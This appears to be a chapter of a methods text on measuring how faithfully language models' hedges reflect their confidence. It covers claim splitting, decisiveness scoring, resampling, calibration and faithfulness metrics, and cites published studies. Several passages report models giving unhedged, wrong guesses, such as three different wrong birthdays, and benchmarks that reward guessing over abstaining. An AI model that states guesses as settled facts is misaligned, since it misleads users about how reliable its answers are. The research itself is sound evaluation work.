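The evaluator's hundred conversations all concerned one date, which the chatbot always gave without a hedge. Ordinary answers are harder to sort, because one paragraph may contain several claims, a guess, a line from a textbook and a draft sentence for the user's essay. Before asking which propositions the model accepts, the tester splits the response into single claims, rewrites each so that it stands alone, sets aside text that asserts nothing, marks each remaining claim as categorical or hedged, and records what each hedge covers. These steps classify claims by the form of the text, so a claim marked as categorical is only a candidate for acceptance.

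### Splitting a response into claims

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) treats a response as a sequence of assertions, each with its own degree of decisiveness. In the paper's example, a model states that Barack Obama is an American politician and then adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure". The first assertion is categorical and the second is hedged, so a single label for the whole response would misclassify one of them.

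A claim here is the smallest part of the text that the writer puts forward as true. "And" usually joins two claims. With "because", the writer makes three claims, one in each part and one about the link between them. A relative clause can contain a claim that is easy to miss. In "Nicholas Trist, whom President Polk had recalled, negotiated the treaty", the writer claims both that Trist negotiated the treaty and that Polk had recalled him.

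A writer who joins claims with "if" or "or" doesn't vouch for the individual claims. Someone who writes "The countries signed in January or February" isn't claiming that they signed in January. Yet the instructions that Yona and colleagues wrote for their scoring model split such alternatives. When an answer places an event in either the first or the second episode of a television season, the scoring model is to extract two assertions and score each 0.5. Those scores reflect how sure a reader can be of each episode, but they leave out the unhedged "either … or" claim. A model can accept that claim without accepting either half, so it should be kept as one assertion.

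Splitting a sentence can also separate a hedge from a claim it covers. In "I think the countries signed in 1848 and California joined in 1850", "I think" naturally applies to both halves, but a careless split makes the second look categorical. The tester should copy the hedge to both claims, although this is inexact. If the hedge means there is a 0.7 probability that both halves are true, each half must have a probability of at least 0.7, or about 0.84 if they are independent and equally probable.

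*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) used a simpler unit, the sentence, and discarded any sentence with more than one marker of uncertainty. This suits short answers to factual questions, but in longer prose, a sentence with one hedged claim and one categorical claim would get a single label.

To make a claim stand alone, the tester replaces pronouns and supplies the time and place. "Mexico ratified it in May" becomes "Mexico ratified the Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo in May 1848". The tester needs this step to compare claims from different conversations, because the same words can express different propositions. The missing details must come from the conversation. If the model wrote "in May" after dating the treaty to 1849, a rewriter who knows some history might supply 1848 and hide the error the tester was looking for.

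### Text that asserts nothing

In the experiment on Moore's paradox, Robin read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet without asserting it. Much of what models write is not asserted either. A useful test is whether the model would have misinformed the user if the sentence were false. A model does not misinform the user when a detective in its story dates the treaty to 1849, even if the date is wrong, or when it plays a confused historian at the user's request.

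Quotations need more care because the words around them often contain a claim. If a model writes "The textbook gives 1849" about the date of a treaty, it asserts that the textbook gives that date, not that the date is correct. A supposition can also be part of a claim. In "Suppose the countries signed in 1849; then California joined a year later", the tester drops the supposition and keeps the conditional claim that if they signed in 1849, California joined a year later.

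Drafts that a model writes for a user are the least clear case. A persuasive speech that the user will deliver expresses the user's claims, but a user who asks for a factual summary of a treaty relies on the model for the facts, even if the summary will appear under the user's name. The tester can list a draft's sentences separately and ask the model afterwards whether each is true.

A refusal to answer contains no claim about the subject, but researchers score refusals in incompatible ways. Yona and colleagues told their scoring model to extract an empty assertion from a refusal and score it 1.0. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, told human raters to score refusals 0. Pooling the two kinds of data would put refusals at both ends of the scale, so it is safer to leave them out.

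### Word lists, judges, classifiers and readers

The easiest way to mark the remaining claims is to search for particular words. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, did this for models' explanations of their verdicts on everyday disputes. Their list has twelve hedges, such as "might", "perhaps", "probably" and any word beginning with "seem", and seven boosters, such as "clearly" and "definitely". Their score is the number of boosters minus the number of hedges, per 100 words of text. Their program ignores a match if a negation such as "not" or "never" appears in the three words before it.

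A list of hedge words has to suit the text being searched. van Nuenen and Sachdeva considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, but when they read 200 uses of these words, none was a hedge. Most were moral verdicts, as in "Your reaction is reasonable". Their final list would still do badly on text about history. It would count "could" in "residents could keep their property" as a hedge, and also the month of May, because the search ignores capitalization. It would miss "I think" and "I'm not sure", and van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that it only partly captures hedges of several words.

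A language model does better at finding the markers. Liu and Cohan had a small Gemini model extract them and checked 300 samples by hand. The model missed no markers, and 97% of those it extracted were correct, so finding hedges in short answers is fairly easy. Judging how much doubt each one conveys is harder, and a yes-or-no label would put "I'm almost sure" in the same class as "I have no idea".

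Yona and colleagues introduced the decisiveness score to capture such differences. For an assertion *A* in a response *R* to a question *Q*,

dec(*A*; *R*, *Q*) = Pr(*A* is true | *R*, *Q*),

which is the probability that a reader would give to *A* judging only from the response. The score therefore describes the impression that the wording makes on a reader, and it may differ widely from the model's own credence. A reader who knows that the countries signed the treaty in 1848 must set that knowledge aside, so a flat "They signed it in 1849" should still score close to 1.

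Yona and colleagues used a second language model as a judge and gave it instructions and worked examples. In one example, an answer that begins with "I think" scores 0.8. To check the judge, they added common hedges to 100 answers and compared its average scores with the probabilities that people in a survey said each phrase conveyed. The two generally agreed. Liu and Cohan ran a larger check with another judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 1,760 sentences covering 16 phrases. People's median for "probably" was 0.70 and the judge's mean was 0.68. For "almost certain", the figures were 0.95 and 0.93. The judge's mean fell within the middle half of people's answers for 13 of the 16 phrases. The largest gap was for "probably not", with 0.25 from people and 0.33 from the judge.

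Agreement was weaker on whole passages. Liu and Cohan also tested eight judges on 800 texts of various lengths that people had rated for *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024). The judges' correlations with the human ratings ran from 0.51 to 0.68, and even the highest accounts for a little under half of the variation in the ratings. GPT-5 reached only 0.55, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, so a tester can't assume that a more capable model is a better judge. The judge's instructions matter too. *MetaFaith* (2025) compared combinations of judge and instructions on the same texts and chose the pair that agreed best with people. Liu and Cohan adopted its instructions.

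*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.85, between the combined scores of several models and human scores. It used Tao and colleagues' collection of hedged answers, which is an easier test because the answers are short and the human scores were heavily filtered. Tao and colleagues had four models write answers to 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, then paid crowd workers to score 10,000 of the answers from 0 to 100, with five scores for each. They kept only the scores close to the average that reliable workers had given at that level, which left 12,762 of the 50,000 scores.

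Tao and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict the scores. Its mean squared error was 51, compared with 183 for GPT-5 under simple instructions and 278 for GPT-5 under the instructions of Yona and colleagues. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 7, 14 and 17 points out of 100. The classifier ran in about a second at almost no cost, while GPT-5 with the decisiveness instructions took over ten minutes and cost about three dollars.

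The comparison favours the classifier, however, because it learned from scores given by the same pool of crowd workers who scored the test, and GPT-5 did not. When Tao and colleagues instead trained the classifier on sentences that a model had been asked to write at each confidence level, without human scores, its error rose to 85, still well below GPT-5's. On the 800 longer texts, Liu and Cohan found slightly less error with their untrained judge than earlier researchers had found with a GPT-4o model trained on human ratings. The classifier's advantage may therefore be limited to text like its training examples. Only 64 of the 1,622 answers in the final test set came from the high-confidence level, so the test also provides little evidence about the border between a strong claim and a categorical one.

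Human readers are the standard for all these methods, because decisiveness is defined as a reader's impression. But readers disagree, and some of the scores that Tao and colleagues removed as noise may have been real differences in interpretation. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. For a few hundred claims, it is probably best to have a model find and score the markers, have three or more people score a sample, and report both the average and the spread of their scores.

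A claim should count as hedged if it contains a hedging marker and as categorical if it doesn't, regardless of its score. "The countries almost certainly signed in 1848" scores about 0.95 but is still hedged, because it contains the marker "almost certainly".

### Hedges that do not mark doubt

People hedge for social reasons as well as from doubt. According to the research that Ulmer and colleagues review, speakers hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, and when the consequences are serious. Hedging reduces their accountability if they are wrong. A teacher may say "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" while having no doubt that the student did. Listeners make some allowance for this. They interpreted "possible" as more likely when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common.

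Models pick up the habit of hedging out of politeness. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different roles. In a neutral setting, most of the models expressed their confidence in words, in numbers, or not at all. When they played a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. Since the questions were the same, the role must explain most of the added hedges. A tester can check whether an "I think" expresses doubt by removing the social reason for it. If a model writes "I think you have the wrong year" to a user but "The year is wrong" about an anonymous text, the hedge was probably politeness.

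A general disclaimer, such as "I can make mistakes, so please check important details", applies equally to every claim in the answer, so it doesn't show which ones are doubtful. It is also compatible with high confidence in each claim. If an answer contains ten independent claims, each with a probability of 0.95, the probability that at least one is false is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. A warning about mistakes is then reasonable even though no single claim needs a hedge. The tester should record the disclaimer once, for the whole answer, and leave the scores for individual claims unchanged. "I'm unsure of all the dates below" is more specific and hedges each date. A phrase like "As of my last update" limits the time to which a claim applies. One model in the study by Yona and colleagues added it to the claim that Mexico last reached a World Cup quarter-final in 1986, meaning that a later tournament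 might have changed the record.

Conditional claims are of two kinds. Some assert a connection between two events. "If the Senate had rejected the treaty, the war would have resumed" categorically asserts such a connection, but doesn't assert that the war resumed. In the other kind, the "if" only identifies which question the writer is answering. Yona and colleagues give an example about the first Harry Potter film, "If you mean the global premiere date, the answer is 4 November 2001", which categorically asserts that the global premiere took place on that date.

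Some hedges are present or missing because of a model's training or instructions. Ulmer and colleagues report that reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, have given negative scores to statements with weakening phrases, which teaches a model to leave those phrases out. None of the five models that Yona and colleagues tested hedged when given an ordinary instruction to answer briefly. Liu and Cohan instructed their models to hedge, so the hedges they collected were partly a response to that instruction. A tester can estimate how often a model hedges by default by asking it a hundred questions with settled answers, such as simple sums. If the model writes "likely" in thirty of the answers, the word carries little information when that model uses it elsewhere. Testing whether a model's hedges match its confidence requires a separate measure of confidence.

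### Two readings of "a 70% chance of rain"

"There is a 70% chance of rain" can be read as a hedge or as a categorical claim. On the expressive reading, the speaker expresses a credence of 0.7 in the proposition that it will rain, so the sentence is a hedged claim about rain. On the descriptive reading, the speaker categorically claims that the chance of rain is 70%. The number is part of that claim, which is true or false in the way that a statement about the temperature is. The same dispute arises over words such as "probably". Ulmer and colleagues mention semantic theories on which a verbal expression of uncertainty is true if the probability of the event exceeds a threshold. On such a theory, a speaker who says "It will probably rain" may be categorically claiming that the probability of rain is above one half.

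Ordinary usage supports both readings. When someone says "If there is a 70% chance of rain, we should move the lesson indoors", the words after "if" seem to describe a possible state of affairs, and the speaker isn't expressing any degree of confidence in rain. But someone who says "70%" without having seen a forecast seems to be expressing only how sure he is, and a person who replies "No, it will stay dry" is disagreeing with him about the rain. Ulmer and colleagues distinguish the internal form "I am 60% certain" from the external form "It is 60% certain", which fits the descriptive reading better.

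The same probability statement can be right on the expressive reading and wrong on the descriptive one. Suppose a model has seen two forecasts, one giving a 60% chance of rain and the other 80%. It is certain that one of them is correct and thinks each is equally likely to be. Its credence in rain should be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, so "There is a 70% chance of rain" is right on the expressive reading. On the descriptive reading, the model would be stating something it is certain is false.

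The right test depends on how the sentence is read, although a single dry day would not refute it on either reading. If the sentence expresses a credence, the tester should check whether the model also gives a credence of 0.3 to a dry day and whether, over many such claims, rain follows about 70% of the time. The tester should not fault the model for planning for dry weather, because it never presented rain as settled. If the sentence describes a chance, the tester can look up the forecast and check whether the model uses 70% as a premise. For example, if rain would cost a school $1,000, the model should give the expected loss as $700. If the model says 70% in one conversation and 40% in another about the same forecast, it has asserted contradictory propositions on the descriptive reading, but on the expressive reading it has expressed different degrees of confidence in one proposition.

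The descriptive reading is usually better when the text gives a forecast or a frequency as the source of the number, and the expressive reading is safer when it gives no source. A tester who is unsure can enter the sentence twice and apply both tests.

### A worked example

Suppose a student asks for help with an essay and a model writes the following paragraph.

> I can make mistakes, so please check anything important. The United States and Mexico signed the Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo in February 1848, and Mexico ratified it in May. I think Nicholas Trist negotiated it for the Americans, although President Polk had recalled him. If the Senate had rejected the treaty, it is possible that the war would have resumed. You could open your essay with "In 1849, a treaty ended the war." Seven of the last ten exam papers asked about the treaty, so there is a 70% chance that yours will.

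The tester records the opening disclaimer as a note on the whole answer and moves the suggested first line of the essay to the list of drafts. If that line stayed among the claims, the paragraph would appear to contradict itself about the date, although the tester may well want to ask the model about it. The tester splits the second sentence into two claims and replaces "it" and "May" with their full forms. In the third sentence, "I think" clearly applies to Trist's role, but the clause about Polk reads as a separate, unhedged claim. In the fourth, the hedge applies to what would have followed a rejection. The last sentence contains a frequency and a probability that the model bases on it. This favours the descriptive reading, but the table includes both readings.

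The scores below are illustrative. The 0.8 for "I think" comes from the worked example that Yona and colleagues gave their judge, and the 0.42 for "possible" is an average that Ulmer and colleagues cite. Categorical claims score 1.0.

| Claim, standing alone | Marker | What the hedge covers | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and Mexico signed the Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo in February 1848 | None | – | Categorical | 1.0 |
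| Mexico ratified the treaty in May 1848 | None | – | Categorical | 1.0 |
| Nicholas Trist negotiated the treaty for the United States | "I think" | The whole claim | Hedged | 0.8 |
| President Polk had recalled Trist | None | – | Categorical | 1.0 |
| If the Senate had rejected the treaty, the war would have resumed | "it is possible" | The result, given a rejection | Hedged | 0.42 |
| Seven of the last ten exam papers asked about the treaty | None | – | Categorical | 1.0 |
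| The student's exam will ask about the treaty (expressive reading) | "70% chance" | The whole claim | Hedged | 0.7 |
| The chance that the student's exam will ask about the treaty is 70% (descriptive reading) | None | – | Categorical | 1.0 |

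## Measuring the confidence behind a claim

A decisiveness score describes how sure a claim sounds. To compare that with how sure the model is, a tester needs a number that doesn't depend on the claim's wording. Researchers mainly get one by asking the model how confident it is, by reading its token probabilities, or by repeating the question and counting how often the answers agree. None of these methods shows whether the model treats a claim as settled. But a model that claims a date of 1848 and answers 1849 a third of the time when the question is repeated has probably not settled on 1848, and a tester should know that before designing longer tests.

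### Asking, reading probabilities and resampling

Verbal confidence is the easiest measure to collect, because it takes one short question and works with any chatbot. The tester asks, "How confident are you, from 0% to 100%, that the countries signed the treaty in 1848?" and records the number. But the number is sampled text, so the model may answer 90% on one run and 75% on the next. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) concludes that a single report can't directly indicate a credence, because the number depends partly on chance. Averaging many reports reduces the effect of chance but leaves a deeper problem. Models learn from human text how people talk about confidence, so a model might say 95% about a treaty date because historians usually sound sure of such dates.

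Reading the answer probability takes almost no extra computation if the provider reveals token probabilities. But different wordings of the same answer split the probability, so the figure for any one of them may be too low. Written reasoning can make the figure too high. Suppose a model's reasoning ends at 1848 in 80 of 100 runs and at 1849 in the other 20, and the model then gives a probability of 0.99 to whichever year it reached. A single run ending at 1848 would show a probability of 0.99, although the model reaches that year only 80% of the time.

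Resampling avoids that error by repeating the whole process. In Keeling and Street's example, if a model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 answers about who directed *Fight Club*, its estimated confidence that he directed it is about 95%. The estimate is rough when the sample is small. If the true rate is 0.8, the standard error is about 0.09 with 20 answers and 0.04 with 100.

The tester has to group the answers by meaning before counting them. Suppose ten answers consist of "1848" four times, "In 1848" three times, "They signed it in 1848" once and "1849" twice. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how widely the answers are spread over different meanings:

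H = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers with meaning *i*. Here the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so H is about 0.50. Counting each wording separately would give 1.28 and make the model look far less sure than it is. H is 0 when all the answers agree and 0.69 when they divide equally between two meanings. Because it describes the whole set of answers, it is the same for the 1848 claim as for the 1849 claim. To score a single claim, the tester needs that claim's share.

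Semantic entropy usually puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. By that rule, "2 February 1848" and "1848" can end up in different groups, although they agree. Liu and Cohan checked for contradictions instead. They drew 20 further responses to each question and had a second model judge whether each response was consistent with the sentence under test. A consistent response counted 0, an irrelevant one 0.5 and an inconsistent one 1, and the sentence's confidence was 1 minus the average. With 14 consistent responses, 2 irrelevant and 4 inconsistent, the confidence would be 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. The judge agreed with human annotators on 98% of 300 examples. The method needs 20 extra responses per question and 20 judgements per sentence, or 100 judgements for a five-sentence answer.

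Resampling can't detect an error that a model makes every time. If the model gives 1849 in all 20 answers, its confidence in 1849 is 1, which correctly describes the model even if the date is wrong.

### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber and colleagues' Minimal Assent Connection is a way to derive a model's credence in a proposition from its token probabilities. The tester asks, "Is it the case that p?" and looks at how the model distributes its probability over the possible replies. Let p be the proposition that the United States and Mexico signed the treaty in 1848, and suppose the probabilities are as follows.

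| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.55 |
| Other assents, such as "Indeed" | 0.17 |
| "No" | 0.05 |
| Other dissents, such as "Never" | 0.03 |
| Hedged replies, such as "Probably" | 0.08 |
| Replies that avoid the question | 0.12 |

The simplest definition makes the model's credence equal to the probability of "yes":

cr(p) = P("yes" | Is it the case that p?) = 0.55.

This is too low, because a model that replies "Indeed" also assents. The tester could force the model to answer only yes or no, but that would change either the prompt or the model, and Hofweber and colleagues want a definition that applies to any model as it stands. They therefore add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent:

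as(p) = 0.55 + 0.17 = 0.72.

This is still too low, because some of the probability goes to replies that have nothing to do with the treaty, such as "As an AI language model, I cannot address this". If developers trained the model to avoid more questions, as(p) would fall even if the model became no less sure of the date. The definition they adopt compares assent only with dissent. With ds(p) = 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 as the total probability of dissent,

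cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)) = 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90.

Listing every form of assent is laborious, so they suggest an approximation that uses only "yes" and "no". Here it gives 0.55 / 0.60, or about 0.92.

Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out hedged replies. A model should say "I am certain that p" only if its credence in p is very high, and a tester can't check whether it follows that rule if the credence already depends on such phrases. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as "p, and I am quite sure of it", and counting only the first half as assent.

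Keeling and Street consider the same formula and reject it. They argue that if "yes" and "no" count because they express attitudes to the proposition, "probably" and "unsure" should count too. Suppose a second model gives "yes" 0.09, "no" 0.01, "probably" 0.50 and "unsure" 0.40. Its credence by the formula is also 0.90, although it gives a plain answer only 10% of the time. But Keeling and Street see no obvious way to include the hedges by combining, say, a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" in a single number. The tester can at least report the combined probability of "yes" and "no", which is 0.80 for the first model and 0.10 for the second, so that readers don't treat the two scores alike.

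They also object that the result depends on the wording of the question. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can produce different probabilities, and there is no basis for treating either wording as the right one. Using several wordings and reporting the spread would show the size of the effect. The tester should also ask about 1849, since a model inclined to agree with whatever it is asked may assent to both years. The definition of credence allows a model to do this, because Hofweber and colleagues treat it as a norm of rationality, not as part of the definition, that credences in p and not-p add up to 1.

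### Whether these numbers measure credences

Keeling and Street have a more general doubt. They think that researchers who attribute credences to models mean it literally, and that the existence of such credences is plausible but unproven. Even if models do have credences, the usual techniques may not measure them.

Part of their case is that a credence should belong to the model, but the share of samples giving each answer depends on settings the user chooses. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 turns an 80% share for 1848 into 94%. Another setting, top-p, restricts sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the same model would never answer 1849. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1, which leave the model's probabilities unchanged.

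That solves the problem of distortion, but they still see no positive reason to expect a credence to appear as a frequency of answers. In people it usually doesn't. Someone who is 80% sure that the answer is 1848 will say 1848 every time, perhaps adding that he isn't certain, rather than say 1849 one time in five.

The best reply is to test whether the confidence scores predict the model's choices. Keeling and Street observe that researchers base their attributions on reports and frequencies rather than on consistent choice behaviour, but testers can collect choices too. The route-planning program, for example, should phone ahead when it is unsure about the bridge and cross without phoning when its credence is above 0.875. If a model's resampling score predicts whether it checks first, across many questions and many penalties for checking, the score explains the model's behaviour as a credence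 is meant to. People relied on thermometers long before they had a good theory of heat, partly because the readings agreed with each other and predicted when water would freeze. Some evidence also suggests that verbal confidence follows commitment. However, each measure needs to be tested separately for each kind of question, because a score that predicts choices about dates might fail for medical advice.

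### Calibration and what it leaves out

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches the model's accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims made with 80% confidence are true. To check this, the tester groups answers by confidence and compares each group's confidence with the share of its answers that were correct. The table shows invented results for 1,000 answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
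|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 240 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 400 | 380 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where *n*_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Here it is 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.07.

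The Brier score for an individual answer is the squared difference between the confidence and the truth, counted as 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. A confidence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the answer is true and 0.81 if it is false. Hofweber and colleagues add up these scores, while others average them. The average for the table is 0.146.

A model can have low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose another model gets the same 790 answers right but gives every answer a confidence of 0.79. Its calibration error is 0, but its Brier score is 0.79 × 0.21, or about 0.166, which is worse than the first model's. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, make the same point with a constant confidence of 0.6. They call the ability to make this distinction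 discrimination, and measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model in the table scores about 0.76, and the constant model scores 0.5.

Published results are not much better than the invented ones. Yona, Geva and Matias report that AUROC is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions, with an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of model and task. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant withholding 52% of its correct answers too. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above, which no method they found had reached on such questions.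 A tester who counts every claim above some confidence threshold as accepted by the model would therefore include many errors and exclude many correct claims.

Calibration is also little evidence of acceptance. A perfectly calibrated model could weigh every claim by its probability and never treat one as settled. In the bridge example, suppose a program assigns a credence of 0.79 to each claim that a bridge is open, and 79% of those claims are true. If it still phones ahead before every delivery, it never accepts that the bridge is open. Conversely, a model that uses 1848 as a premise in every conversation accepts it even if its confidence scores are badly calibrated.

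A model can become well calibrated through pretraining alone. Pretraining penalises a model more the less probability it gave to the text that actually came next. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a model gave too much probability to a whole class of likely texts, scaling that class down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the error. The paper reproduces OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. On Hofweber and colleagues' account, the better-calibrated version had no beliefs, because it was purely pretrained.

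### Comparing the wording with the confidence

With a decisiveness score and a confidence score for the same claim, the tester can measure how faithfully the wording conveys the confidence. For a response R with L claims, the score that Yona and colleagues introduced in 2024 is

F(R) = 1 − (1/L) Σ |dec(*A*) − conf(*A*)|,

where the sum runs over the claims *A* in the response. Suppose a model writes "The countries signed the treaty in 1848", with no hedge, and 12 of 20 further answers agree. Decisiveness is 1 and confidence is 0.6, so the faithfulness score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Adding "probably", with a decisiveness of about 0.7, would raise it to 0.9. The score also penalises needless hedging. If all 20 answers agreed, "possibly", at 0.42, would score only 0.42.

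Faithfulness does not require the claim to be true. Yona, Geva and Matias write that a user could take "I am confident" from a faithful model to mean that it would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" to mean that it might well give a conflicting one. They think this is more achievable than eliminating errors, because a model can convey its own uncertainty without knowing when it is wrong.

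A simple average gives too high a score to a model that is usually confident. If a model never hedges, and its confidence is 0.95 for 90 claims and 0.35 for 10, it averages 0.89 even though it misrepresents its confidence in all 10 doubtful claims. Yona and colleagues therefore group the responses by confidence and weight each group equally, which lowers the score in this example to 0.65. They call this measure conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). When confidence covers the whole range from 0 to 1, a model that never hedges scores 0.5.

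A model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence can score above 0.5 on cMFG, although *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes 0.5 as the score of any such model. For example, a model that gave every claim a hedge with a decisiveness of 0.5 would be off by 0.25 on average and would score 0.75. A tester should therefore report the correlation between decisiveness and confidence along with cMFG.

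In Yona and colleagues' study, models without special instructions scored close to 0.5. *MetaFaith* found the same or slightly lower scores, with average decisiveness often near 1 even when the models were very uncertain. Telling models to express uncertainty raised their scores by up to 0.2, and no wording of the instruction was consistently best. But both studies found that decisiveness remained only weakly correlated with confidence, so some of the improvement may have come from models hedging more overall rather than hedging the claims they were less confident in.

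### Whether "probably" has a stable meaning for a model

These scores judge a model's hedges by how people understand them. But a model might use "perhaps" in its own way, for instance whenever its confidence is about 0.9, and a tester who knew this could work out the model's confidence from the word. Liu and Cohan tested that possibility in May 2026 with 13 models from the Gemini, GPT-5, Qwen3 and Llama families. They asked the models questions from 11 datasets on subjects including general knowledge, science and the meaning of sentences, and told them to hedge according to how uncertain they were. For each model, dataset and marker, they averaged the confidence of the sentences containing the marker, using the resampling procedure described above. They treated the absence of a hedge as a separate marker.

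The average confidence behind a marker varies between datasets, so markers do not have a fixed meaning, and a table that translates them into confidence levels for one kind of question is unreliable for another. For Qwen3-32B, the average for "probably" ranged from 0.58 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, to 0.96 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The model's average for "possibly" on SciQ was 0.86, higher than its average for "probably" on SimpleQA. Across the 13 models, predicting a sentence's confidence from its marker gave an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 when the prediction was based on the same dataset, and 0.12 to 0.29 when it was based on a different one.

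Much of the stability in how a model's markers rank by confidence comes from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Liu and Cohan ranked each model's markers by average confidence and compared the rankings between datasets. Most models had correlations of about 0.7 or higher when unhedged sentences were included. Without those sentences, the correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models, from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5 and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash. Larger models generally used each marker more consistently, but the differences between their markers were smaller. A tester can therefore learn something about a model's confidence from whether it hedges, but very little from whether it chooses "probably" or "likely".

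Some of the instability may come from the measurement. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, and the sentence received a confidence of 1.00. An answer naming a different city would contradict the claim about his birthplace, but arguably not the statement that the model was uncertain about it. Hedged sentences are hard to contradict, which can make the model look more confident than it is. Removing the hedge before checking for agreement would avoid the problem. Liu and Cohan's marker list also included "often", which is part of the claim in sentences like "Colder oceans are often more hostile to algae". These faults could change individual averages, but they don't easily explain why the confidence measured for the same word in the same model's answers varies so much between datasets.

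### Why models guess without hedging

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong and all without a hedge, though it had no settled date behind any of them.

Kalai and colleagues explain such guesses by how models are pretrained and how they are later tested. No pattern predicts birthdays, so a model can't learn one in pretraining. They prove that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the fraction of them that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but they argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0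 for anything else. If a model has credence *c* in its best guess, the expected score is *c* for guessing and 0 for abstaining, so guessing is better whenever *c* is above 0. Even a random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

They propose telling the model that a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a stated confidence target. Guessing then has an expected score of

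*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above 0 exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model with a credence of 0.8 would expect to lose 1 point by guessing and should abstain. A tester can also use this rule as a measure of confidence, by raising *t* and noting when the model stops answering. That would supply some of the evidence from choices that the reply to Keeling and Street needs, provided that the model understands the rule and tries to score well.

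The argument shows what a model that maximises its test score would do, not how much benchmarks have shaped any actual model. It also explains why models answer instead of abstaining better than it explains why they leave out hedges. If a grader gives "probably 1848" full credit, a model can keep the hedge without lowering its score. Ratings from people who prefer confident answers may do more to discourage hedging.

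Yona, Geva and Matias plotted the results of leading models, working without search tools, on SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark of short factual questions. Most models rarely declined to answer and made many errors. The more cautious ones made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, and no model came close to answering nearly everything correctly while abstaining from the rest. Longer reasoning has not clearly helped. They cite several studies in which it increased hallucinations or made models less willing to abstain, though other studies found that reasoning models express their confidence better.

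For a tester, this means that flat wording is weak evidence of acceptance. Suppose a model accepts 70% of the answers it gives, and words 99% of those answers flatly, but also 95% of the ones it doesn't accept. The probability that it accepts a flatly worded answer is then

(0.7 × 0.99) / (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.71,

so noticing the flat wording has raised the probability from 70% to only 71%. If the model worded only 30% of its unaccepted answers flatly, the same observation would raise it to about 89%.

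## Testing whether the model stands by what it says

Accepting a claim means relying on it while doing something else. A confidence score comes from questions about the claim itself, so even an accurate score does not show whether the model accepts the claim, as the examples of the delivery program and the lawyer showed. To find out whether a model relies on 1848, a tester has to use a commitment test, which creates a situation where the model would behave differently if it relied on the claim than if it doubted it.

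### Four commitment tests

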